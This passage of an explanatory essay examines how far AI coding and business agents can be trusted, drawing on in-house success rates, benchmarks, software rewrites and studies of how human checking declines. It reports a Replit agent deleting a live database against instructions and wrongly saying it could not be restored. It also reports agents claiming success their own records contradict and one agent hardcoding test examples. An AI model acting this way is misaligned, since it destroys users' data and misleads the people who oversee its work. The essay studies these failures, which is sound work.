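Professional tests also differ in which jobs they include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues worked with 14 specialist companies to produce GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). They chose fields where they expected the best models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. An employer who chose it for software work because of its overall rank would have wrongly generalized from one kind of task to another.

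### Inside OpenAI

Tests of real work usually involve few tasks, because people have to prepare and judge them. OpenAI has instead studied the work that its own researchers give to agents every day. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a report that OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates how often agents complete this work without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

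| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company measured success from January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person, then looked for evidence of how the task had turned out. Nobody timed people on these tasks or scored each result by hand. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. The November report used an updated method, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

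Leaving out uncertain cases could change the success rate substantially. If the classifier couldn't determine the outcome of one task in five, and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Silent failures are a particular concern because a classifier may count a wrong result as a success if the researcher didn't notice the mistake either.

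Success also depended on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and deliver them to users. Seeing an agent monitor training runs for a week would have given a researcher good reason to trust it with more monitoring but little reason to trust it with that code.

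This difference complicates the comparison with March because, as OpenAI cautions, its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of delegated tasks and the rest was code for running models. The overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if agents hadn't improved. People can also become more ambitious and delegate harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

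Changes in how people delegate probably don't explain the whole improvement. Success more than doubled on the longer tasks, and over the same months models also improved on fixed tests, where nobody could choose easier work. But the figures measure how well agents perform together with the people who delegate to them, so a new user who picks tasks at random should expect a lower success rate than researchers who have spent months learning what to delegate.

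Agents can also be useful when people help them. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If the same were true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, they would have completed more than 70% with or without help. The actual figure is probably somewhat lower, since agents had improved and may have needed less help.

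OpenAI's researchers seem to find agents valuable even at these success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They can hold both views because experts can often recognize a bad result quickly and discard it, which would be harder for an employee who isn't an accountant to do with accounting work.

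### Naam's comparison

Naam used these figures, along with Google's, to argue that METR's chart and forecasts that extend it greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as in-house ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, and Naam found that those implied by *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, were more than 110 times as long as the companies' own. Naam blames test design. If a program has to judge success, test makers will tend to choose tasks with clear answers, but real work includes many tasks without them.

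Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. Anyone who draws that conclusion from a 12-hour horizon is generalizing from clean tests to messy jobs.

The strength of Naam's argument depends on model horizons that nobody measured directly. Naam inferred them from Epoch's capabilities index, and choosing different models gives very different results. When Naam used the best model available on September 1 instead of matching the models to those in the companies' data, the estimated horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's, or about four times the ratios in the matched comparison.

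The in-house horizons are partly extrapolations too. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's two October success rates into a rough horizon. Using the logarithmic midpoint of each time band, the rates are 46% for tasks of about 2.8 hours and 35% for tasks of about 5.7 hours. This gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam's ratio of 133 implies a slightly shorter in-house horizon for OpenAI, about 12 minutes. However, the success rates include no tasks shorter than two hours, so the 16-minute estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve for shorter tasks.

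Naam also responds to the objection that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, or to find a bug that isn't there. METR tries to use tasks that a skilled person can complete, so its agents rarely face this problem. Impossible tasks have an especially large effect on an 80% horizon. If they made up 20% of the work, a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, however short the tasks were. If that were the case at OpenAI, counting only the possible tasks would raise success to 58% and 44%, lengthen the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, and lower Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to about 12.

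Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' in-house figures don't represent the best agents in use. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings. The estimate measures how much work Claude did, while OpenAI's figures measure how often agents succeeded, so comparing them can't establish which company's agents are more reliable. Naam's complaint that Anthropic should publish more is fair, because the missing data could weaken or strengthen the argument.

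### Messiness or measurement

The 33-fold difference in horizons makes the gap look larger than it would to someone delegating a particular task. METR's curves are shallow, so a moderate difference in success rates corresponds to a huge difference in horizons. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about what The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra, and a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's. It should succeed at about 83% of tasks in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour band. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46%, a gap of 37 percentage points, which is serious but easier to explain than a factor of 33.

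Messiness could account for all of it. If each messiness factor still lowers success by about 8 points, research work would need four or five more factors than METR's average task has, and it could easily have that many.

Differences in measurement could also explain most of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and its contractors took at least five times as long as staff who knew the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long an experienced OpenAI researcher would need, a three-hour task at OpenAI might be a 15-hour task on METR's scale. The expected success rate would then fall from 83% to about 65%. If a fifth of the tasks were also impossible, it would fall to about 52%, close to the 46% that OpenAI found. Both adjustments are guesses, though not extreme ones.

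The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to messiness. OpenAI could find out by asking its researchers to attempt a random sample of delegated tasks. This would show how long the tasks really take people and how many are impossible, and reviewers could score the agents' work on the same sample.

The evidence that messiness lowers success is much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio. Under METR's holistic scoring, the same agent's success rate on the same tasks dropped from 38% to zero, and rewriting vague instructions raised the same model's success rate. These results came from older models, so the effect may be smaller now, but the recent failures at Epoch and in ShellBench are of the same kind. An employee who delegates the accounts should expect a lower success rate than a clean test of the same length would suggest, probably by tens of percentage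 points if much of the context is missing. The evidence is far too imprecise to justify dividing the agent's horizon by 33.

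## From a working prototype to maintainable software

Suppose the employee gets tired of filing expense claims one at a time and asks an agent to build a small web app the whole firm can use. By the end of the afternoon, the agent has built a page where people can upload a receipt, check the form the app has filled in and submit it. The employee tries it with five receipts and it works every time, so the app looks nearly finished.

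### Why the visible part is the quick part

In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy named this way of working "vibe coding". The programmer describes what to build, accepts the AI's changes without reading them, pastes any error messages back in, and can "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy thought it suited throwaway weekend projects. Many people now use the term for almost any programming with AI, but the original meaning is more useful here because it matters that nobody has read the code.

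That is fine for a prototype, which only has to show that an idea could work. But the employee tested only the uses they had in mind. Nobody has tried a three-page receipt in Japanese yen, checked whether one colleague can read another's claims by changing a number in the web address, or found out what happens when 200 people submit claims in the last hour of the month. Three years of old claims are still in a spreadsheet, and somebody will have to move them into the app without losing any. Next year the tax rules will change, the employee may have left, and whoever updates the code will be reading it for the first time.

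None of this is visible on the screen. If one claim in 200 has some feature that breaks the app, there is a 97.5% chance that five test receipts will all work, but a firm that files 1,000 claims a month will see about five failures a month. Visible mistakes are also the easiest to find, since anyone can notice a missing button. Security holes have to be looked for, and the only way to find out whether a stranger can maintain the code is to have one try it.

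### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which changes become part of the program and have to maintain the code afterwards. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three well-known Python projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. The changes were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a vetted version of the benchmark on which Cognition had reported Devin's score. All but 31 had passed its automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

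Maintainers can be harsh reviewers, so METR also had them review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. The adjustment is uncertain because, with only 47 changes reviewed, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

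Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, and the tests had missed these failures. The repairs were also small, since the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects may reject good solutions, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. METR looked for this problem and found it in only one of 27 problems, so overly strict tests can't explain much of the gap.

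The agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the measured gap is out of date. It is unclear whether the gap is closing, because the finding that test scores rose faster than approval rates depended on which models METR included.

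### Two examples and six unseen cases

Someone who orders software usually describes what they want and gives a few examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents handle such orders. The coding agents had to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or one that answers questions about a database, from a written requirement and two example cases. They could run their program on the examples, see the score and improve it. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on six cases that the coding agent had never seen. These covered features that the requirement described but the examples left out.

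Five models each built ten agents from scratch, for 50 builds in all. By the end of development, 11 of the programs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, while the other 39 averaged about 11.6, so a nearly perfect score on the examples did not indicate a better program. In one build, the model had written its two examples directly into the code.

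Most failures were easy to notice. In 58% of the runs the researchers traced on unseen cases, the program failed a basic validity check, nearly always because it had stopped with an error or run out of time. But an AI reviewer's ratings of the source code did not predict these failures, since programs that scored zero were rated about as highly as the others (44.2 against 45.8, leaving out the weakest builder).

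Other failures gave no visible sign. In a separate set of tasks, the builders added features to existing products. One modified documentation tool ran without errors and reported that it had finished, but left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every unseen case. In nine of the 61 final reports that Wang and colleagues checked, the builder reported success even though its own records contradicted this.

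The scoring was severe. A crash counted as zero, and the unseen cases deliberately went beyond the examples, so a score of 9.9 does not mean that a typical agent-built program does a tenth of its job. AI models graded the results. No human programmers took the test, so how well they would have done with two examples and no chance to ask questions is unknown. The main comparison also left out the strongest current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

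The gap between examples and unseen cases is more informative than the scores themselves, and it persisted when the researchers repeated the ten tasks with two and a half times as long for each case. The programs then averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases. Giving the builder two examples instead of none raised its score by about 30 points on each of two tasks, but giving it four didn't raise the score further. With only three builds per condition, the effect of those extra examples is uncertain.

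Luck also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same addition to a tutoring program three times, and the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on unseen cases.

The employee's five receipts are like the two examples. If the agent had them while it was building the app, we can infer very little from the app's success on them about whether it will handle a sixth.

### Code that grows round after round

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski et al., 2026) tests what happens when agents have to keep extending their own code. It has 20 programming problems, divided into 93 stages in all. Each stage adds requirements, and the agent has to build on whatever it wrote before. None of the 11 models completed any problem from first stage to last.

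The code also got worse as it grew. The share of repetitive or unnecessary code rose in about 90% of the runs, and the share of the program's complexity found in a few tangled functions rose in 80%. Human-written projects tracked over time stayed roughly level on both measures. Asking for cleaner code improved the agents' initial code but did not stop the decline. Code that scores poorly on these measures can still work, but each later change becomes harder because there is more to read and more that can break.

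Errors can also accumulate over a long task when an agent structures the code poorly. Code with a poor structure chosen in the first round may pass every test in that round and cause trouble only in the fifth, when a new requirement doesn't fit. A user who judges each round by whether the new feature works won't notice the problem until then.

Agents may do no better with a well-made program that people wrote. In AgentSWE, agents added features to established products such as Aider and OpenHands, and the best two averaged 31.6 out of 100 on unseen cases. In 28 of the 33 builds that produced anything to test, some of the new features were missing, never used by the program or only partly working. In eight of the ten products that DeepSeek-V4-Pro modified, the finished version still violated a requirement despite feedback about that violation during development.

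### Security holes and live data

An app can do everything its user asks and still be insecure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents 200 feature requests from real open-source projects and tested the results for both function and security. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. About five in six of the working solutions had a security flaw, so a working feature was poor evidence of a safe one. The researchers chose requests where human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability, so the result can't show that agents are less careful than people.

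Repeatedly asking a model to improve code can make the code less secure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had a language model repeatedly revise its code without human review and examined 400 versions. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. They tested a chat model on short pieces of code, so a current agent might do better, especially if it can run a security scanner. But anyone who vibe codes by repeatedly asking for improvements is following roughly the same process.

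In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database against instructions while building an app for Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had enjoyed trying the agent enough to keep using it for days, and by then the app held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

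That separation is standard in professional software. A prototype doesn't need it, because deleting made-up data does no harm. But Lemkin's app had gradually acquired real records while its builder still had the freedom suited to an experiment. The employee's expense app would change in the same way when a colleague submitted the first real claim, though nothing on the screen would look different.

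### Feeling faster

If so much of the work is in the less visible parts, people may misjudge how much time an agent saves. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks in projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%.

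METR later said that the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown a little less surprising, presumably because someone still has to fix code that passes the tests but falls short of the project's standard. The developers who were slowed down also knew their code extremely well, which left less for an AI to add.

Data from a follow-up trial, reported in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), suggest that the slowdown has ended and that newer models speed developers up materially. The size of the speed-up is hard to measure, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer won't do the first half without AI and keeps those tasks out, the estimated effect will be zero. Many developers also run several agents at once,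 so the time from start to finish on one task no longer measures how much work it took. METR is changing its methods for these reasons.

Developers may continue to misjudge how AI tools affect their speed even after the tools stop slowing them down. The developers in the study were experts who had just done the work themselves, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A user who has never read the code has less information on which to base an estimate.

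### Two rewrites that worked

The best evidence against this pessimism is that agents have rewritten very large programs that people depend on every day. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many memory mistakes before the program can run.

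*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that doing the job by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and that the team would never have done it.

Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, as Sumner discloses, so outside evidence is important. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his own computer. The rewritten Bun was already running on a great many people's machines, and according to Sumner hardly anyone had noticed.

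The other large rewrite was at GitHub, which moved the software that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. It produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that, by Toub's own accounting, the work took about $120,000 in model use and three weeks of his time, and would have taken a whole team a year or two without agents.

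GitHub promoted this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true in a narrow sense, because Toub drove the project while teammates reviewed the work and connected the new code to other software. But no human read all 800,000 lines, so professional software can be good enough to use even when people have read only part of it. Both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents and, like other published successes, can't show how often such projects work, but they do show that agents can do far more than produce prototypes.

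### What the rewrites started with

Bun and the Copilot software both existed already. Engineer's Codex points out that in a rewrite the old program acts as a specification, so an agent can check the old code to see how to handle an odd input. The expense app has no earlier version that shows how to handle a three-page receipt in yen. The author of a new app has to decide such cases, and often discovers the right answer only when users complain.

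Bun also had an unusually thorough set of tests, written in a different language from the program, so they worked unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests. A program is much less likely to pass all of these by accident than to pass two examples.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* breaks down the 11-day schedule, and little of it was spent writing code. The agents translated all the files in about two days, producing more than half a million lines of plausible code, none of which worked. A vibe coder could easily have stopped there, but the agents still had to fix about 16,000 compilation errors, spend about two days getting the tests to run, and spend another three or so getting them to pass on every system that Bun supports.

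Sumner's knowledge mattered throughout. He spent three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every change, instructed to find reasons it was wrong. Agents began overwriting each other's work within minutes, and Sumner noticed and changed their instructions. He read much of the code himself, comparing the old and new versions side by side. The Pragmatic Engineer concludes that others could repeat the project with a motivated engineer who knows the code, tests they can trust and a large budget, and that the budget is the smallest of the three obstacles.

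GitHub reduced the risk differently, by replacing one component at a time in the version it was already shipping, with automated tests and human review. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes. GitHub also published 135 releases during the rewrite, so users were running each part soon after the agents wrote it, and a mistake in one part was easier to trace than it would have been after a single switch.

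Even with these advantages, Bun's new version introduced 19 known bugs that the old one didn't have, all since fixed. Several were bugs that a prototype's author never sees. One crashed the program when a certain type of text had an odd number of bytes. Another lowered the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. A third broke only the version for users, because the agents had copied a necessary step into a check that Rust runs in the developers' testing version but removes from the finished program.

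The release took about nine times as long as the 11-day rewrite. According to Bun (2026), Sumner merged the new code on May 14, and the stable version came out on August 20. In between, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and set up automated tests that feed the program strange inputs around the clock. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a longtime user, complains about repeatedly missed release dates and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. The release also contained many new features and more than 2,900 fixes, so the rewrite may not have caused the delay. Still, a backlog like that suggests that agents can propose changes faster than a project can decide which ones to accept.

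It is too early to know how easy either program will be to maintain over the years. Bun has a good chance of being easy to maintain, because the agents followed the old code almost line by line and the people who understood the old version can read the new one. Nobody starts with that kind of understanding of the expense app's code. But the employee has a record of how the firm handled past claims, and could run a few hundred of those claims through the app and compare the results with what the accountant approved.

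## How early successes reduce checking

Testing an AI expense agent on a few hundred old claims might take an afternoon, and an employee who has just watched it handle five receipts may think the test is unnecessary. When small tasks go well, people tend to check less and delegate more. Longer tasks contain more mistakes, but people who check less find fewer of them. The agent's record then looks better than it is, which seems to justify checking even less.

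### A record that improves when nobody looks

Suppose an agent succeeds at a share s of its tasks, and a share v of its failures are obvious without any checking, such as a crash. If the user checks a share c of the runs, and a check always finds the error, the user will see a success rate of

1 − (1 − s)(v + (1 − v)c)

A user who checks everything sees the true rate, s. For a user who checks nothing, only the obvious failures count against the agent.

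Li and colleagues' test of business workflows suggests how small v can be. The test used programs to check the company's records directly, so it could count failures that a user might have missed. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 85% ended with a message that marked the work as done and asked no question. In 81% of the failures, the agent had also changed something in the records, so it had visibly done some work. Someone who also looked for an error message in the last tool result would still have accepted 67% of the failures. In 43%, the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for.

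The 12 models succeeded in 34% of their runs. A user who accepted every clean ending could have estimated the success rate at about 90%. That is an upper limit, because the models may have admitted in some final messages that part of the work was missing.

In the earlier example, an agent that gets 98% of steps right completes 90% of five-step claims and 30% of 60-step reconciliations. If 15% of its failures are obvious, the employee will see these success rates:

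| Share of runs checked | Expense claims | Reconciliations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 30% |
| Half | 94% | 60% |
| None | 98.5% | 89.5% |

An employee who checks every claim and none of the reconciliations will therefore think the agent is about equally good at both.

Silent failures can also make an agent look reliable. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 of the 507 workflows in all 20 runs. If most of those failures ended without a visible error, a user who never checked the results would think the agent had finished the job every time.

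### Why attention fades

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research from before AI agents existed on how people supervise automated systems, in aviation and elsewhere. It describes two related problems. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Automation bias is relying too heavily on a system's advice, so that people miss problems it doesn't flag or follow its wrong recommendations. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't fix complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

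People became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention. Delegation normally involves such competing tasks, since an employee who hands over the accounts usually does so to work on something else.

Asking people to approve each action doesn't solve the problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the actions are probably harmless. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request partway through each session was replaced with the text of a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

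Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it stood to benefit if people did badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have lost interest sooner than someone with more at stake. But if the employee had to approve each of the 60 steps of the reconciliation and caught errors at the testers' average rate, the chance of correct accounts would rise only from 30% to 35%.

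Users refuse 3% of an agent's individual actions, but the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of those rejections may be changes of mind, but the difference suggests that people think more carefully about a few large questions than about many small ones.

### More autonomy with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

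Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, which requires paying attention. But users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. The rise in interruptions is therefore weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems, because it could happen even if people were paying less attention overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes how small the increase is.

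The comparison has other problems. New users start with approvals switched on, so some of the change may come from people finding a setting they would have preferred from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. People who got poor results from the agent probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

People seem to be least involved in complex work, where errors are more likely. In a study of agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Part of the reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

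These figures can't show that early success causes people to delegate more. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total. One tested a related link by randomly assigning people to do two short tasks either with a chatbot or alone. They then chose whether to use the chatbot for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone.

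The chatbot users were also less likely to think they would have been faster alone, although in another of the studies, using AI made easy tasks take about ten seconds longer. A person who does a task only once can't notice the slowdown. The experiment used questions like "What is 27+56" rather than long agent tasks, and the extra use may have come from habit instead of trust. Still, it shows that using an AI can lead people to use it more even when it isn't helping.

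### Agents' estimates of their own success

People can ask an agent whether it succeeded instead of checking its work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent using the same model inspected the code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
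|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models gave failures almost the same scores as successes, so their estimates give a user little help in deciding which results to check first. Subtracting 40 points from every estimate would correct for overconfidence but leave the ranking unchanged. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the correct one higher about 58% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 about 55% and Gemini 3 Pro about 51%. Guessing would give 50%.

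Seeing the finished code may have made the estimates worse. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before work began than after seeing the code, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution required a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. After reading a plausible solution, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

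Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of failed solutions that received a score of at least 70% from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the scores of good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so the model became less confident but no better at telling them apart.

The reviewers could read the code but not run it, and an agent that can run tests should do better. The models are also about a year old. Rabanser and colleagues found newer agents better calibrated but not consistently better at telling their successes from their failures. A user needs that distinction to decide which results to check.

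### Failures that users excuse or forget

People can see an agent fail and still not count the failure against it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. Each did two tasks that the researchers had chosen because they were simple and feasible, such as planning a holiday or making slides.

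Participants were generally impressed, even when tasks failed, and one called the experience "worth it in every sense of the word". Yet 14 of the 31 had at least one operational error. Operator tended to freeze without an error message, and many users didn't realize anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One participant who hadn't noticed the failure attributed this to "my own ignorance of the platform".

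People new to agents may be especially forgiving, and the agents in the study are now old. Not all participants trusted the agents. One said they would plan a trip by hand first and then compare it with the agent's version, which is a thorough check but saves no time.

Experienced users instead forget to check an agent's work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defined 23 types of failure from Reddit posts about agents, then used an AI model to search 163,487 posts for them. The model found 4,367 posts that described at least one type. In about 10% of the failures in those posts, an agent reported doing something it hadn't done. One user later discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

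The researchers then surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate to agents. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only about half described a specific failure. The failures they recalled covered 14 of the 23 types, but after reading short descriptions of the types, participants reported having experienced all 23 between them. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Users who decide how much to check based on the failures they remember will therefore probably check too little.

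Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with such failures. But the survey included only people who still used agents often, so it left out anyone who had given up on them after a disaster.

Participants expected the types of failure they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. If they were right, the failures people remember surviving are mostly mild and visible, so they are a poor guide to the damage an unnoticed failure could do. But experience can also make people more careful. After an agent changed more than it should have, one participant began reading the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

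### From pilot to wide use

Firms can go through the same loop. A pilot often involves a few enthusiastic people, well-chosen tasks and close attention to the results. Suppose the agent gets 80% of its work right and the pilot's staff fix 90% of the errors. The finished work will be 98% correct, and management may conclude that the agent is ready. If the firm then gives it to hundreds of busy people who, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, catch only 13.6% of the errors, the finished work will be 83% correct. Retesting the agent on its own wouldn't reveal the decline, because the agent hasn't changed.

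A company can also change how much all its employees check at once. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made automated review of the agent's actions the default for all 550 employees. The software company Gusto adopted automated review because engineers were bypassing the checks entirely to avoid constant permission requests. Asking for fewer approvals may therefore have increased oversight at Gusto. Both accounts come from a vendor describing its customers, and neither compares errors in the finished work before and after the change.

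Headline failure rates for AI pilots reveal little about how often firms expand too soon, because the rates depend on which firms are counted and what counts as success. Suppose 100 firms consider an agent, 25 run a pilot and 10 end up using it widely. The failure rate is 90% if it includes every firm that considered the agent, but 60% if it includes only those that ran a pilot. If success requires a measurable increase in profit, the rate will be higher, partly because some firms have only just started.

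Such figures can also misclassify projects. If a firm cancels a project because a careful pilot exposed serious errors, the pilot was useful, but a survey may count the project as a failure. The survey may also count a rollout as a success because nobody has noticed the agent's mistakes. Managers can report only the problems they know about, so a survey of managers can be wrong in the same way as the employee's record.

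### When checking less is reasonable

Checking takes time, and someone who checks everything forever loses much of the benefit of delegating. Let f be the probability that a result is wrong, d the share of errors that a check finds, L the cost of an error that gets through and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

f > k / (d × L)

Suppose checking an expense claim takes $2 of an employee's time, a check finds 90% of errors, and an error that gets through costs $50. Checking is worthwhile if more than 4.4% of claims are wrong. By Laplace's formula, the estimated failure rate after n claims, all correct, is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 4.4% after 21 claims. An employee who has checked 21 claims and found no errors can reasonably stop checking every one.

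Only claims the employee checked count toward the estimate. If they checked three and accepted the other 18 unchecked, the estimated failure rate is still 20%. An employee who later checks a random one in ten claims, and judges the agent only by those, will still have an unbiased record with about a tenth of the checking.

Checking less can also be a sensible response to better agents. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so silent failures may have inflated the success rates at both dates. But most of this work was software, which people can run to see whether it works. When failures are that easy to see, v is close to 1, and users can check less and still know how well the agent is doing.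 Anthropic notes that checking a result can take much more effort in medicine, law and finance.

The reconciliation is one of those harder cases. If checking it costs $200 and a missed error costs $5,000, the threshold is again 4.4%, because both costs are 100 times those for a claim. But the 21 correct claims provide little evidence about the reconciliation's failure rate, which is 70% for the agent in the table. At one reconciliation a month, collecting 21 checked successes would take almost two years, and by then the firm would probably be using a different agent.

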